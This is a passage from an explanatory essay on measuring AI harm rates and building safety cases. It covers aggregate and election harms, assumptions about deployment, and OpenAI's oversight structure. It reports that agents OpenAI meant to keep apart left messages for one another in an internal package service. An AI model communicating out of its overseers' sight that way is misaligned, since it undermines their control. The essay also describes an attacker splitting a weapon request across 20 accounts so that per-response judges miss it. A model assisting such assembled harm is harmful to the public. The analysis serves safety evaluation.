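The first two rates differ by a factor of 500,000, and each is correct for its own population. This is the sceptic's strongest example, but the choice of population isn't arbitrary, because it depends on what the rate is for. Estimating total harm requires the average over responses, while the new customer needs its own rate.

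If there is no cap on each customer's volume, a single contract can change half of the query distribution overnight, and no sample of earlier customers would predict the change. A restricted claim can handle this with a cap and separate tests for any customer above it.

The agents may also affect one another. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for each other in an internal software package service. A million agents can therefore be much closer to one large trial than to a million small ones, and testing each agent alone might never reveal what they do together.

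### Harm that no single response contains

An attacker who wants to make a weapon could ask for one step at a time from 20 different accounts. If a judge who sees each response separately would correctly label it harmless, then the harm rate, the rate over all of next year's responses and the highest p(x) are all zero. These quantities are well defined, but none of them measures the harm that the combined responses could enable.

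The developer therefore has to judge something larger than a response, such as a conversation, an account or a group of linked accounts. Judging every combination of responses is impossible, since a billion responses form about 500 million billion pairs, and an attacker may need more than two responses. Investigators have to start from signs that certain accounts are linked. OpenAI uses AI agents and people to look for misuse after release, and can combine information from several accounts.

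Once investigators have grouped the accounts, a developer can ask what share of groups obtained a dangerous set of answers. But this population of groups is much harder to sample than responses are, because skilled attackers try to hide the links between their accounts. If they get half the steps from another company's model, neither company has all the evidence. A claim about harm assembled from separate answers should at least state which links between accounts the developer can detect.

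### Harm that appears only across many users

Other harms can occur without an attacker. Suppose 20 million people ask an assistant about an election, and its answers lean so slightly towards one candidate that any single answer could have come from a fair adviser. If the answers change the vote of one person in 200, they change 100,000 votes. Someone judging the answers individually would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the same small influence on so many people.

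Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *performative power* for how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. To measure this kind of influence, a developer can compare people who receive the assistant's answers with a random group who receive something else. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point in a close election, each group would need about 157,000 people.

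Even a good experiment can miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the model, such as a change in how candidates campaign. For such effects, a whole country's use may count as one trial, and the developer has too few elections to estimate a rate. Releasing the model region by region provides a few comparisons, which let the developer make a claim about the measured influence instead of a harm rate per response.

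Rules based on single events can also overlook this kind of harm. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Slightly bad medical advice to millions of people could cause more than 50 deaths without any single incident reaching this threshold.

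### What safety cases assume about use

A safety case can make all these limits explicit, because it sets out the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Dong and colleagues start with a target for a whole system, such as being at least as safe as a human doing the same job. They trace how failures of individual parts could cause an accident and derive a limit for each part. For a classifier, the limit is on the probability of an error on a random input, so the argument depends on an operational profile. They propose to keep estimating the key quantities while the system is in use, so that engineers can update the argument.

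They tried this on underwater and ground vehicles, whose surroundings engineers can largely describe. A case for a general assistant would need assumptions about people. It might include the following:

| Assumption | Who can check it | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant uses only the tested tools and system prompts | The developer for its own products, customers for theirs | A change to a tool or prompt |
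| No customer receives more than a million responses a day | The developer, from billing records | A customer who passes the limit |
| Medical questions make up less than 5% of traffic | The developer or an outside assessor, from a random sample of logs | An upper confidence bound above 5% |
| No general jailbreak is public | Red teams and investigators | Someone publishes one that works |
| Attackers don't combine answers from several accounts | Investigators who can link accounts | Evidence of a coordinated group |

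The developer can check the first two assumptions almost completely for its own products. The evidence for the last one is much weaker, because finding no coordinated groups could mean that there are none or that they hide well.

OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in September 2026. They concern training, and propose requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. During training, the company chooses the tasks, tools and network access, so it needs few assumptions about the public.

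OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers training through public release. 日本時事新聞 describes how the company's safeguards change between these stages. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so isolation matters less and the model's own behaviour matters more. Public release greatly increases the number and variety of users, tasks and environments. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, but the evidence comes from the narrower setting the model is about to leave.

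OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If a safeguard fails, the company investigates even when no harm has resulted. Any employee can propose publishing the incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements about publication. OpenAI therefore holds most of the evidence that could invalidate its own conditional claims, and it decides how much of that evidence outsiders see.

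Such a claim would be easier to trust if outside assessors had access to this evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors would also need random samples of real traffic, a list of the tools in use, and the authority to report that an assumption has failed in order to check a claim about a whole deployment.
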